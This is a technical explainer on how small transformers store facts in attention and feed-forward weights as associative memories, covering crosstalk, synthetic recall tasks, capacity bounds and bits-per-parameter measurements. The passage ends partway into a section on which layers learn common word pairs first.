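# How Transformers Learn Facts: Loss Plateaus and Hallucination in Associative Memory Models

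## Facts, weight matrices as memories, and the two test tasks

Factual recall is a language model's ability to supply a fact, such as the capital of France, from its own weights, the numbers that determine its output. A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. Nearly all current ones are transformers, which process text in a stack of similar layers. Developers train the model on a very large body of text, adjusting its weights in small steps so that the word that actually comes next becomes more probable, and facts get into the weights along the way. Researchers understand only part of how this happens. They disagree about which layers hold the facts, and they want to explain when false answers appear, why training can run for a long time without any progress on facts, and why later training on new facts tends to damage the old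 ones.

These questions are hard to study in commercial models because nobody has a complete list of the facts in their training text or a count of how often each one occurs. Theorists therefore study very small transformers whose weight matrices act as associative memories: a matrix returns a stored output vector when given the matching input vector. Experimenters train small but otherwise ordinary language models on invented facts, so that they have the complete list.

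The idea of a matrix as a memory is much older than the transformer. Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, trace it to a group of papers from 1972, including one by Teuvo Kohonen that defined the "correlation matrix memory" still in use today. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) recounts how the idea entered research on language models through work published from 2021 to 2023. This work first interpreted one part of the transformer layer as a table of keys and values, then located facts about a subject in the middle layers by intervening on those layers, and then described recall as attention moving the subject, followed by a lookup. Another 2023 paper treated the weights as sums of stored pairs.

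### Facts, tokens and loss

In this line of research, a fact maps a subject and a relation to one answer. For example, the subject France and the relation "capital" map to Paris. Requiring a single answer excludes relations such as "a city in", since Paris and Toulouse would both be correct for France. In a collection of facts, *S* is the number of subjects, *R* is the number of relations, and *D* is the largest number of possible answers to any one relation. If every subject has an answer for every relation, there are *S* × *R* facts.

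A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has an embedding, a list of *d* numbers that represents it inside the network. Training an ordinary language model adjusts the embeddings along with the other weights, but in most of the toy models the embeddings are random and stay fixed.

The training task is next-token prediction. The network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary from the tokens so far. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Cross-entropy loss measures the prediction error as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural.

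A model that gives the right token probability 1 has a loss of 0. A model that spreads its probability evenly over *K* candidates, one of them right, has a loss of ln *K*, which is 2.08 nats for eight candidates. The loss has no upper limit. It is 13.8 nats when the right token gets a probability of one in a million, so a confident wrong answer has a much higher loss than an even guess. Training lowers the average loss by gradient descent. At each step, the optimiser computes which direction of change in each weight would reduce the loss, and moves the weight slightly that way.

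### The two parts of a transformer layer

A text of *T* tokens enters the network as *T* vectors, $x_1,\dots,x_T$. Each layer processes them with attention and then a feed-forward network.

Attention consists of several heads that run side by side. To produce its output at the last position, a head gives each token a weight between 0 and 1 and adds up the weighted vectors after passing them through a matrix:

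$$\text{head}(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\sum_{i=1}^{T}\alpha_i\,W_{OV}\,x_i,\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{\exp(x_i^\top W_{KQ}\,x_T)}{\sum_{j}\exp(x_j^\top W_{KQ}\,x_T)}$$

The key-query matrix $W_{KQ}$ determines which tokens the head attends to, and the output-value matrix $W_{OV}$ determines what the head outputs from those tokens. Much of the theory of factual recall concerns which matrix changes first in training.

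The feed-forward layer, also called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), takes the vector *h* at one position and returns $B\,\sigma(Ah)$. The matrix *A* has *m* rows, where *m* is the width of the layer, and σ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The matrix *B* maps the result back to *d* dimensions. Together, the two matrices have 2*md* weights.

A feed-forward layer processes each position separately, so when the subject and relation appear at different positions in a sentence, only attention can combine them. Either kind of layer could store the facts, because both contain matrices large enough to serve as memories.

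### A matrix that stores pairs

The simplest associative memory is a single matrix. Suppose there are *N* inputs, each with one correct output. Every input *x* has an embedding $e_x$, every possible output *y* has a vector $u_y$, and *f* is the rule that assigns to each input its output. All vectors have length 1. The memory is a sum with one term per pair:

$$W=\sum_{x} u_{f(x)}\,e_x^\top$$

Each term is an outer product, a *d* × *d* matrix built by multiplying a column vector by a row vector. To retrieve the answer for an input, one multiplies its embedding by *W*, takes the inner product of the result with each output vector, and chooses the output with the largest inner product.

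*Factual recall in linear associative memories* (Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard, 2026) illustrates the problem with cities as inputs and countries as outputs. Suppose the stored pairs are Paris with France and Tokyo with Japan, the two city vectors have an inner product of 0.1, and the two country vectors have an inner product of 0.05. Multiplying *W* by the vector for Paris gives the vector for France plus 0.1 times the vector for Japan. France scores 1 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 1.005, while Japan scores 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.15. The retrieval is correct, but the other stored pair adds a small error.

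Gradient descent produces this matrix for at least one simple loss. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) considers the negative sum of all the correct scores, $-\sum_x u_{f(x)}^\top W e_x$. Its gradient with respect to *W* is the outer-product sum with a minus sign, so one step of size 1 from the zero matrix yields exactly the memory above. The construction is therefore a plausible first approximation to trained weights. Training with cross-entropy loss takes many steps and ends with a better matrix. According to Giorlandino and colleagues, the outer-product rule scatters the correct scores widely around their average, whereas the best possible matrix keeps them just above the highest wrong score and so can store more pairs in the same space.

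Nichani and colleagues use fixed random embeddings, although real models learn theirs. They argue that a large network uses its embeddings for many purposes, so the embeddings can't be tailored to a single associative memory. This argument is reasonable for a matrix deep inside a large model, but weaker for a small network whose only task is to recall facts.

### Crosstalk

The error in the Paris example has a name, crosstalk: what other stored pairs add to a retrieval because their input vectors overlap with the one presented. It sets the limit on what a matrix of a given size can hold. Written out in full, the score of answer *y* for input *x* is

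$$u_y^\top W e_x=\sum_{z}\,(u_y\cdot u_{f(z)})\,(e_z\cdot e_x)$$

with one term for each stored pair *z*. If the vectors are orthogonal, i.e. at right angles to one another, every unwanted term is zero. But a space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* orthogonal vectors, so a memory of this kind stops at *d* inputs although the matrix has *d*² entries. Random vectors offer a way past that limit. Two random unit vectors in *d* dimensions are nearly orthogonal: their inner product averages zero and typically has a size of 1/√*d*, which is 0.1 when *d* = 100. One can have far more than *d* of them, at the price of some noise.

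The size of the noise follows from the formula. For the correct answer, the term for *x* itself contributes exactly 1. Each of the other *N* − 1 terms is a product of two small overlaps, about 1/*d* in size and of random sign, and such a sum grows with the square root of the number of terms. The correct answer therefore scores 1, give or take √*N*/*d*. A wrong answer lacks the 1. It has the same noise, plus the overlap between its own vector and that of the correct answer, which makes its typical size

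$$\sqrt{\frac{N}{d^2}+\frac{1}{d}}$$

If a wrong answer is the right answer to another stored input, the overlap between the two inputs adds a second 1/*d* under the root. When each input has its own answer, this applies to every wrong answer.

With *d* = 100, the matrix has 10,000 entries. The table shows what happens as the number of pairs grows. The second column includes the second 1/*d* term. The third uses Barnfield and colleagues' estimate of the highest wrong score, √(2(*N*/*d*²) ln *N*), which is somewhat too low in the first row because it leaves out the small 1/*d* terms. The last column uses a normal distribution for the difference between the right score and one wrong score, with the mean and variance that Nichani and colleagues derive.

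| Pairs stored (*N*) | Typical size of a wrong score | Highest wrong score, estimated | How often one given wrong answer beats the right one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.17 | 0.30 | practically never |
| 1,000 | 0.35 | 1.2 | about 1 time in 60 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 4.3 | about 1 time in 4 |

With 100 stored pairs, the memory is reliable because the correct answer scores about 1 and every wrong answer scores much lower. With 10,000 pairs, as many as the matrix has entries, the memory is useless.

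In the middle row, any single wrong answer rarely scores higher than the correct one. If something else had already narrowed the candidates to eight, errors would occur roughly one time in ten. But with all 1,000 answers in the running, the correct one has to score higher than 999 wrong answers, and the best of those typically scores above 1, so more than half of all retrievals fail. The number of candidates therefore matters as much as the noise in each score. The capacity theorems for these memories contain a logarithm for the same reason.

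A single matrix does worse when many inputs share an answer. Suppose 1,000 inputs have only ten different answers, each belonging to 100 inputs. For a given input, each wrong answer's score then includes 100 overlaps of size 0.1 at full strength, which add up to a typical size of 1, as large as the correct score. Real facts often share answers in this way, as when many people have the same birthplace. A feed-forward layer, with its nonlinear step, can handle this, but a single matrix of this kind cannot.

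The memory described so far takes one input, but looking up a fact requires two, a subject and a relation. A transformer must find both in the text and combine them before it can look up the answer, and the first test task consists of little more than these steps.

### Test task one: a subject and a relation among noise

Nichani and colleagues designed a task that keeps the bare structure of factual recall and discards language. There is a fixed dictionary that gives an answer for every pair of subject and relation. To make a training example, a program takes these steps:

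1. It draws a subject and a relation.
2. It puts them at two random positions in a sequence of *T* tokens, the last position excepted.
3. It fills the other positions with noise tokens, drawn at random from a separate list.
4. It puts an end-of-sequence marker at position *T*.

The token after the marker is the answer from the dictionary, and the model has to predict it. The sequences have no grammar, so the subject may come before or after the relation, with any amount of noise between them. Their positions carry no information about the answer. The model has to pick out the subject and the relation from the noise and store the dictionary in its weights.

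One important assumption is that the answer sets of different relations do not overlap. If the relations are "capital" and "president", for example, no capital is also a president. The relation alone therefore narrows the possible answers to at most *D*, while the subject alone narrows them to one for each relation. The three researchers tracked the loss over time with *S* = 16, *R* = 4 and *D* = 8, which gives 64 facts and 32 possible answers. A model that has learned only the list of answers guesses among 32, at a loss of ln 32, or 3.47 nats. A model that uses only the relation guesses among eight, at a loss of 2.08 nats. A model that has learned all 64 facts reaches a loss of 0.

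The network, like the data, is simplified. It has a single layer, with attention followed by a feed-forward part, and its embeddings are random and fixed. For their proofs about training, the researchers simplified it further by dropping the feed-forward part, removing the softmax from attention (the result is called linear attention) and making all the embeddings orthogonal. Orthogonal embeddings have no crosstalk, so crosstalk cannot explain any order of learning that the proofs establish.

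The task has no test set in the usual sense, because every fact appears in training. Each example has new noise and new positions, but never a new fact or a new wording of an old one. The task can therefore show how a network stores a dictionary, but not whether a model has learned a fact or only a sentence that contained it.

### Test task two: invented people

That distinction is central to the second task, which Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues introduced in *How do language models learn facts?* (2025). They reserve the word "knowledge" for information that a model has stored independently of the wording of the text. A model that can complete only one particular sentence about Paris has only memorised that sentence. Distinguishing knowledge from memorisation requires testing each fact in words that the model has never seen used for it.

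The material consists of artificial biographies in ordinary English. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) introduced data of this type, with 100,000 invented people, and Zucchet and colleagues adapted it. In their version, each person has a first, middle and last name, out of 810 million possible combinations, and no two people share a full name. Each person also has six attributes: birth date, birthplace, university, major, employer and current location. In the terms of the first task, the person is the subject, the attribute type is the relation and the value is the answer.

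Each sentence is a template filled in with a name and a value, such as "James Frida Zhu is a native of Shanghai." The researchers used a large language model to help write 25 templates for each attribute, and they checked by hand that the name and the type of attribute come before the value in every template. Otherwise a model could have stored the fact and still be unable to predict the value, because the preceding text would not make clear which person or attribute the value was for.

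For each person separately, they set aside 5 of the 25 templates for evaluation and trained on the other 20. The templates set aside for one person appear in other people's training sentences, so the model has seen the phrasing in training but not in combination with this person. A low evaluation loss therefore cannot come from memorising the sentence.

Every biography in training is newly generated. The program picks a person, picks one of the 20 templates for each attribute, fills in the gaps and shuffles the six sentences. That allows about 46 billion different biographies per person, so the model almost never sees the same one twice. In a comparison by Zucchet and colleagues, the random order of the sentences proved crucial, and some variety of wording was also necessary. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, had used 50 templates for each attribute.

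Two other changes to the original setup affect what one can measure. In Allen-Zhu and Li's data, the city where a person works depended on their employer, so a model that had learned where each company has its headquarters could infer the city from the employer. Zucchet and colleagues removed this dependence, so that no fact follows from any other. Allen-Zhu and Li also trained their models to answer questions about the people, which would be too slow to repeat at every stage of training. Zucchet and colleagues instead measured progress directly from the model's loss on the tokens of the attribute values.

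They call this quantity the attribute loss. To compute it, the researchers sum the cross-entropy losses over the tokens in each value and average the sums over the six attributes. They use the sum because it equals the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole value, so "Shanghai" counts the same whether it consists of one token or three. A stricter measure, the attribute accuracy, counts a value as correct only if the model gets every token right.

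### The no-knowledge baseline

Zucchet and colleagues compare a model's loss with a no-knowledge baseline, which is the loss of an ideal model that has learned how the values are distributed but nothing about any individual. For birthplace, the ideal model gives each of 800 equally likely cities a probability of 1/800, so its loss is ln 800. The baseline is the average of such logarithms over the six attributes, so computing it requires only the number of possible values for each.

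| Attribute | Possible values | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Birthplace | 800 | 6.68 |
| Current location | 800 | 6.68 |
| University | 200 | 5.30 |
| Major | 100 | 4.61 |
| Employer | 500 | 6.21 |
| Birth date | about 200 × 12 × 31 = 74,400 | 11.22 |
| **Average** | | **6.78** |

The number of dates is so high because the program draws year, month and day independently, so some of the invented people have impossible birth dates such as 31 February. An average of 6.78 nats is equivalent to guessing among about 880 equally likely values.

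A model whose attribute loss falls below 6.78 must have learned something about particular people, with one small exception. In a population much smaller than 74,400, many birth dates never occur, so a model could lower its loss slightly by learning which ones do, without linking any date to a person. The average also doesn't show which attributes a model has learned. Birth dates alone make up more than a quarter of the total, so a model that recalled birth dates perfectly and nothing else would have a loss of 4.9.

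The baseline also applies to people who did not appear in the model's training data. The lowest possible expected loss for them is 6.78, which a model would achieve if its predictions reflected its lack of information about them. A higher loss means that the model is overconfident on unseen subjects, putting too much probability on particular wrong values.

The counterpart of the baseline in the first task is ln *D*, the loss of a model that uses the relation and ignores the subject. The two tasks otherwise differ in almost every respect. The biographies are English text, and the standard model trained on them has eight layers, 44 million non-embedding weights, and learned embeddings. Birthplace and current location share one list of cities, so their answer sets overlap. Research on factual recall still uses both designs, as the survey of earlier work in *Understanding Contextual Recall in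 Transformers* (2026) shows, and Zucchet and colleagues describe the first task as a simplified version of theirs that can be analyzed theoretically.

The two are linked by the question of whether mechanisms derived for one layer with fixed embeddings explain the loss curves of an ordinary small language model. If they do, it is still unknown whether they also hold for models trained on real text, where nobody controls which facts appear or how often.

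## How attention or feed-forward layers can store facts in a one-layer transformer

A one-layer transformer can store facts in the output-value matrices of its attention heads or in the two matrices of its feed-forward layer. Nichani and colleagues prove that either one is enough on its own. For each, they give explicit weights for a task in which a subject and a relation appear among noise, and they show that a network with these weights answers every question correctly. Both designs are built from associative memories, so the network size they require depends on how many pairs such a memory can hold.

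### The capacity of a single memory

For a single matrix, the theorem assumes random embeddings and *N* inputs that all have different answers. With high probability, the outer-product matrix then retrieves every answer correctly if

$$d^2\gtrsim N$$

where ≳ means "at least, apart from constants and powers of logarithms". The matrix has *d*² weights, so the number of pairs it can hold grows almost in proportion to its number of weights. A matrix of rank *m*, i.e. the product of a *d* × *m* and an *m* × *d* matrix, needs *md* ≳ *N* instead. The low-rank case matters because attention heads are usually narrow, which gives their output-value matrices a low rank.

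Orthogonal embeddings would waste most of this capacity because they limit the memory to *d* inputs, so storing 1,000 pairs takes a million weights. Giorlandino and colleagues calculated that with random embeddings and large *d*, the best possible matrix can store *N* pairs until *N* ln *N* reaches *d*²/2. For 1,000 pairs, this formula gives *d* ≈ 118, or about 14,000 weights. They derived it for a simplified version of the problem, and a separate proof has since shown that the original version has the same capacity.

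The theorem's own guarantee is much looser. As Barnfield and colleagues restate it, *d*² must be much larger than *N*(log *N*)⁴, so the guarantee covers 1,000 pairs only when *d* is well above 1,500. The theorem gets the rate of growth right, but it can't be used to estimate the size of an actual network. When Nichani and colleagues trained single matrices with cross-entropy loss and measured the largest *N* at which accuracy reached 99%, the required *d*² grew like *N* log *N*, consistent with the sharper formula.

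The condition that all answers differ matters because, if many inputs share an answer, the capacity of a single matrix can fall to about *d*, no better than with orthogonal embeddings.

A feed-forward layer doesn't have this weakness. In the construction, the *m* rows of its first matrix are random, so each of the *m* hidden units responds to a random mixture of the input's coordinates. The second matrix is again a sum over the stored pairs, with weights that depend on how each hidden unit responds to each stored input. If *m* is large enough, the output for input *x* is approximately

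$$\sum_{z} u_{f(z)}\,(e_z\cdot e_x)^k$$

A single matrix corresponds to *k* = 1. A higher power leaves the term for *x* itself at full strength, because 1 to any power is 1, and shrinks all the others. With *k* = 3, an overlap of 0.1 becomes 0.001. In the earlier example of 1,000 inputs with ten different answers, using *k* = 3 cuts the typical crosstalk in a wrong score from 1 to about 0.04.

The price is the number of hidden units. A finite *m* adds noise of its own, with a variance of order *N*/(*md*), and this gives the capacity condition for a feed-forward memory:

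$$md\gtrsim N$$

The layer has 2*md* weights, so its capacity is also nearly proportional to its size. The proof assumes that σ is a polynomial of high enough degree and that *d* is at least some small power of *N*, and it uses a linearised version of the network. The trained memories in the experiments used ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, and followed the same rule, with *md* growing like *N* log *N*. When the number of possible answers was fixed at 32, *N* grew in direct proportion to *md*, without the logarithm.

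### Storing the facts in attention

Both designs begin with the same filtering step. Each head has a list of subjects or a list of relations, and its key-query matrix makes it attend to tokens on that list. Writing φ(*z*) for the embedding of token *z* and "end" for the end-of-sequence marker, the matrix is

$$W_{KQ}=\beta\sum_{z\in\text{list}}\varphi(z)\,\varphi(\text{end})^\top+\frac{\beta}{2}\,\varphi(\text{end})\,\varphi(\text{end})^\top$$

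with a large constant β. The last token is always the marker, so a token on the list gets an attention score of about β, the marker gets about β/2, and noise tokens get about 0. Softmax then exaggerates these differences. With β = 20, a listed token receives *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000, times the attention weight of the marker. If no listed token is in the sequence, nearly all the weight goes to the marker, and the output-value matrix maps the marker's vector to zero. In any given sequence, therefore, one head reads the subject, another reads the relation, and the rest contribute nothing.

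In the attention-only design, the output-value matrices store the facts. They map each subject to the sum of all its answers and each relation to the sum of all its possible answers. Writing *A*(*z*) for the set of answers that belong to token *z*,

$$W_{OV}\propto\sum_{z\in\text{list}}\;\sum_{a\in A(z)}\varphi(a)\,\varphi(z)^\top P$$

where *P* is a projection onto a random subspace whose dimension is the width of the head, *d*ₕ.

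Take two countries, France and Japan, and two relations, "capital" and "currency". One head lists the countries and another lists the relations. Together they store the following associations:

- France → Paris + euro
- Japan → Tokyo + yen
- capital → Paris + Tokyo
- currency → euro + yen

If the sequence contains "France" and "capital", the network adds the two heads' outputs, and each answer's score is the number of heads whose output includes it.

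| Answer | Vote from "France" | Vote from "capital" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Tokyo | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| euro | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| yen | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Paris gets the highest score because it is the only answer on both lists. With random embeddings, the votes are not exactly 0 or 1, but the proof shows that each is within 1/5 of the value it should have. The correct answer therefore scores at least 8/5, and every wrong answer scores at most 7/5.

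The attention-only network stores the fact that the capital of France is Paris as two separate associations, one between Paris and France and one between Paris and capitals, and recovers the fact by adding them. This works only because the answer sets of different relations do not overlap. In the synthetic biographies, however, birthplace and current location draw on the same list of cities. If a person was born in Shanghai and now lives in Berlin, both cities are associated with the person and with the relation "birthplace", so they would receive equal scores. The attention-only design could not identify the birthplace without some further mechanism.

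The theorem requires *Hd*ₕ ≳ *S* + *R* for a network with *H* heads of width *d*ₕ. Each head can separate the answers of only about *d*ₕ tokens, and every subject and relation must be assigned to some head. The embedding dimension must also satisfy *d* ≳ max(*R*, *D*), because a subject's output is a sum of up to *R* answer vectors, a relation's output is a sum of up to *D*, and a vector with *d* coordinates can hold only about *d* answers before they become unreadable.

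An attention layer has 4*Hdd*ₕ weights, since each head has four matrices of size *d*ₕ × *d*. If there are at least as many relations as answers per relation, the two conditions together require a number of weights roughly proportional to the number of facts, *SR*. Otherwise, they require disproportionately many weights. The biographies have six relations, and a birthplace can be any of 800 cities. That relation alone would require *d* to be about 800, and the network would need more than 100 times as many attention weights as there are facts.

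### Storing the facts in the feed-forward layer

In the other design, the attention heads filter as before, but their output-value matrices pass on the subject and relation vectors instead of translating them into answers. In the proof, the subject and relation each occupy half of the dimensions, so they do not interfere. The feed-forward layer then maps the sum of the two vectors to the answer.

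This step needs the nonlinearity. A single matrix applied to a sum gives the sum of what it would give for each part, so it can only add a contribution from "France" to a contribution from "capital", which is the voting scheme again. A feed-forward layer can respond to the combination. For subject *s* and relation *r*, its output is approximately proportional to

$$\sum_{s',r'}\varphi\big(a(s',r')\big)\,\big(\varphi(s')\cdot\varphi(s)\big)^p\,\big(\varphi(r')\cdot\varphi(r)\big)^k$$

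where *a*(*s*′, *r*′) is the answer to a stored fact and *p* and *k* are odd numbers. Suppose that *p* = *k* = 3 and that different tokens overlap by 0.1. For the question about France's capital, the stored fact about France's capital has weight 1. The fact about France's currency matches the subject but not the relation, so its weight is 1 × 0.001. Japan's capital also gets 0.001, and Japan's currency gets 0.000001. Paris now wins by a wide margin, whereas in the voting scheme Tokyo and the euro each had half its score. The tie between Shanghai and Berlin disappears too, because the layer stores a person's birthplace and current location as separate entries.

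Filtering again requires *Hd*ₕ ≳ *S* + *R*. The feed-forward layer must satisfy *md* ≳ *SR*, which is the earlier capacity condition with one stored pair per fact. Up to logarithms, it must also have at least as many hidden units as there are facts sharing any one answer, because the noise from all those facts affects the same answer. A relation has *S* facts and up to *D* answers, so the average number of facts per answer is about *S*/*D*. The embedding dimension can be small. The informal theorem requires only that it exceed a power of a logarithm, and the formal theorem adds a small power of *S* and *R*.

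The table applies these conditions to a case the researchers also tested, with *S* = *R* = 32 and *D* = 8, which makes 1,024 facts. It leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Design | Condition | Purpose | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | *Hd*ₕ ≳ *S* + *R* | Tell every subject and relation from the noise | 64 |
| Attention only | *d* ≳ max(*R*, *D*) | Keep sums of answers readable | 32 |
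| With feed-forward layer | *md* ≳ *SR* | Store one entry per fact | 1,024 |
| With feed-forward layer | *m* ≳ most facts with one answer | Limit noise on shared answers | 4 on average |

The attention-only design has 4 × 64 × 32 = 8,192 weights. The other design has 2 × 1,024 = 2,048 weights in the feed-forward layer and 4 × 64 × *d* in attention. With *d* = 16, attention has 4,096 weights and the total is 6,144.

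In this example, recognising the subject and the relation takes more weights than storing the facts. With only a few relations this would be true at any scale, because the number of weights is proportional to *Sd* for recognition and to *SR* for storage. This is partly because the embeddings are fixed and random. Nothing in them marks a token as a subject, so the heads have to list every subject. A network that learned its embeddings could presumably give all subjects a common component and recognise them by it with far fewer weights.

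These counts illustrate how the conditions fit together, but the theorems do not apply at these sizes. The formal version of the attention-only theorem multiplies each condition by the sixth power of a logarithm, a factor that exceeds four million for this example's vocabulary of 385 tokens. Experiments are needed to determine whether networks of realistic size can store facts at close to the predicted rate.

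### Trading one kind of weight for the other

Nichani and colleagues trained one-layer transformers with ordinary softmax attention and a feed-forward layer on the same task. Each sequence had 32 tokens, and every training step used 1,024 new sequences. For each network size, they searched for the largest dictionary the network could learn to at least 99% accuracy within 16,384 steps, using the best of three learning rates. They kept *D* at 8 and increased *S* and *R* together.

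They also varied the network's shape, meaning how its weights were divided between attention and the feed-forward layer. The published version, which Nichani and colleagues presented at a 2025 conference, lists 23 shapes. The total width of the heads and the width of the feed-forward layer each range from a quarter of *d* to four times *d*. Across these shapes, the number of facts stored grew linearly with the total number of weights. The same trend appeared with 4 heads and with 16, when each relation had as many possible answers as there were subjects, and when there were many more subjects than relations (*S* = *R*²).

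The theorems require either the attention weights or the feed-forward weights to be numerous enough to store all the facts, but in the experiments a large combined total was enough. The researchers take this as evidence that a network can store facts in both places at once.

A second experiment held the dictionary at *S* = *R* = 32 and *D* = 8 and varied the numbers of attention and feed-forward weights separately. Networks with fewer feed-forward weights still reached nearly 100% accuracy if they had more attention weights. Extra feed-forward weights could also make up for fewer attention weights, but only down to a certain number of attention weights, below which accuracy dropped. The theory predicts such a minimum, because only attention can pick the subject and relation out of the noise.

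The match between theory and experiment concerns only how much the networks stored. A network could reach the same accuracy with weights very different from those in either design.

### The fewest bits that can hold the facts

Neither design could be improved by much, because the weights have to hold all the information in the dictionary of facts. In the 1,024-fact example, each answer is chosen at random from eight possibilities, so recording it takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Since no fact can be inferred from another, the whole dictionary takes 1,024 × 3 = 3,072 bits.

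Nichani and colleagues turn this argument into a theorem. A learner sees a randomly drawn dictionary, writes down a model of *B* bits, and later has to answer every question from the model alone. If its expected loss is zero, then

$$B\ge SR\log_2 D+(1-c)\,RD\log_2\frac{|V|}{D}$$

where |*V*| is the size of the vocabulary and *c* is an unspecified constant between 0 and 1. The first term is the cost of recording which of its *D* possible answers each fact has. The second is the cost of recording which tokens are possible answers to each relation. It matters less as the number of subjects grows, because the list of capitals, for example, has to be stored only once. The theorem holds when there are enough subjects relative to *D* and the vocabulary is at least twice as large as the set of answers. The 1,024-fact example is too small for it, but the 3,072 bits follow from counting alone.

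A companion theorem covers models too small to store every answer. If each input has *M* equally likely answers, a model of *B* bits can store the answers to about *B*/log₂ *M* inputs. It does best by storing the answers to the most frequent inputs and guessing the rest. If input frequencies follow a power law, with the *x*-th most common input appearing in proportion to *x*^−α for some α above 1, the loss cannot fall faster than *B*^(1−α). With α = 2, doubling the model's size at best halves the loss.

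These bounds are in bits, whereas the capacity theorems count weights, and the two are interchangeable only if each weight holds a modest number of bits. Other theorists have shown that about √*N* weights can memorise *N* labels, but each weight then needs about √*N* bits, so the total is still about *N* bits. The outer-product matrix, however, still works when each weight is rounded to on the order of log *d* bits. The designs are therefore optimal up to logarithmic factors, although the bound treats the embeddings as given and does not count them.

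### How many bits a trained model stores per weight

The bounds don't show how close an ordinary language model comes to them. Allen-Zhu and Li measured this in *Physics of Language Models*, using a lower bound of the same kind. The bound gives the smallest number of bits that a model's parameters must contain, given its losses on the names and attributes of invented people. Dividing this number by the number of parameters gives the capacity in bits per parameter.

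In the biographies, each person's attributes contain 47.6 bits of information. Recording which names exist, out of 160 million possible ones, adds about 7 bits per person in a population of a million. The models used the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with some modern changes. They had between 1 million and 500 million weights, and the populations ranged from 10,000 to 10 million people.

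When each fact had appeared 1,000 times in training, the peak capacity was about 2 bits per parameter, and no model exceeded 2.3. At 2 bits, the million people would fit into about 27 million weights. Depth and width made little difference, except that models with a single layer did slightly worse. The figure also depends on good training conditions:

- With only 100 appearances per fact, the peak was about 1 bit per parameter.
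- When seven eighths of the training text was worthless filler, the capacity for useful facts that appeared 100 times fell by a factor of 20.
- Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits did no harm, while rounding them to 4 bits reduced the capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter.

Allen-Zhu and Li also removed all the feed-forward layers. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the attention layers still stored close to 2 bits per parameter. This result, from multi-layer models trained on English text, is good evidence that attention can store facts on its own. When each fact appeared only 100 times, however, removing the feed-forward layers lowered capacity by a factor of more than 1.5, so these layers seem to help a model learn facts faster even when it doesn't need them for storage.

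At 2 bits per parameter, the 3,072 bits of the small example would fit into 1,536 weights. The theorists' two hand-built designs use 6,000 to 8,000 weights before any logarithmic factors, so trained models appear to store facts more compactly.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) later measured a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter, in *How much do language models memorize?* They trained GPT-style models on strings of random tokens, which contain no patterns to learn, and calculated how much the trained model shortened an encoding of those strings. The saving levelled off at this figure as they increased the amount of data. The average was 3.51 bits with 16-bit weights and 3.83 with 32-bit weights, so doubling the precision added less than a tenth. Single-layer models with 16-bit weights ranged from about 2.9 to 3.9 bits.

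The two results are compatible because they measure different things. A model has to reproduce a random string only as it appeared in the training data, whereas the biographies present each fact in many wordings and orders. Handling that variety may take up some of the model's capacity, although neither experiment isolates the cause. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two estimates into a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

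*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) applies a similar test to LoRA adapters, which are small low-rank matrices that developers add to a finished model and train while the original weights stay fixed. An adapter on the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B stored 2.00 bits of random sequences per adapter weight. This is a lower bound because training was short and the measure did not count partly learned sequences.

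All these measurements agree with the theory that storage is proportional to the number of weights, but they are not evidence for the particular constructions. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) argues that earlier constructions do not explain why real models store facts at the best possible rate. It gives an explicit feed-forward memory that reaches this rate without the extra logarithmic factors, provided that the embeddings are spread evenly in all directions. A construction that is optimal up to logarithmic factors can still use many more weights than necessary. For the same number of facts, the new memory needs at least 10 times fewer weights than earlier constructions, and 15 to 63 times fewer inside a transformer.

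### From possible weights to trained weights

The theorems about the two designs prove that weights exist that answer every question, but not that gradient descent will find them. A memory on its own is fairly easy to train. One gradient step on a simple loss produces the outer-product matrix, and gradient descent can learn the linearised feed-forward memory on a loss with no misleading local minima. A complete transformer is harder to train because the filter and the memory have to develop together. The output-value matrix receives a useful signal about France only when some attention falls on France, and attending to France lowers the loss only when the matrix already returns something useful for France.

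Nichani and colleagues' proofs about training do cover this interaction, but in a network with orthogonal embeddings and no feed-forward layer. That network's embedding dimension equals the size of the vocabulary, so the proofs don't address how to fit many facts into a small network. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (2026) studies gradient descent in a one-layer network with overlapping embeddings and a feed-forward layer. In its experiments, the trained networks reached the optimal capacity, proportional to *md*, only when the sequences were short.

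If a network's embeddings are trained, they can also store facts. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* describes a design in which each subject's embedding contains all its answers, superimposed, and a very small feed-forward layer selects the one that matches the relation. A trained network that answers every question correctly might use any of these designs, a mixture of them, or something else, and only examining its weights can show which.

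## Which parts hold the facts after training

Asking where a trained network stores a fact mixes up three questions. The first is where the fact could be stored, and the capacity theorems show that it could be in attention, the feed-forward layer, or both. The second is which weights change when the network learns the fact, which depends on the data and the training method as well as the available capacity. The third is which weights make recall fail when a researcher alters them.

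Even in a very simple network, recall can depend on parts that don't store the answers. In both of Nichani and colleagues' hand-built designs, damaging the key-query matrices destroys recall completely, although these matrices contain only lists of subjects and relations.

### Why feed-forward layers learn common word pairs first

In *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024) studied which weights change first when a network learns two kinds of prediction. After "John gave a book to", the word "the" is a likely continuation simply because "the" often follows "to". If the text has mentioned Mary, her name may be a better prediction, but finding it requires reading the context.

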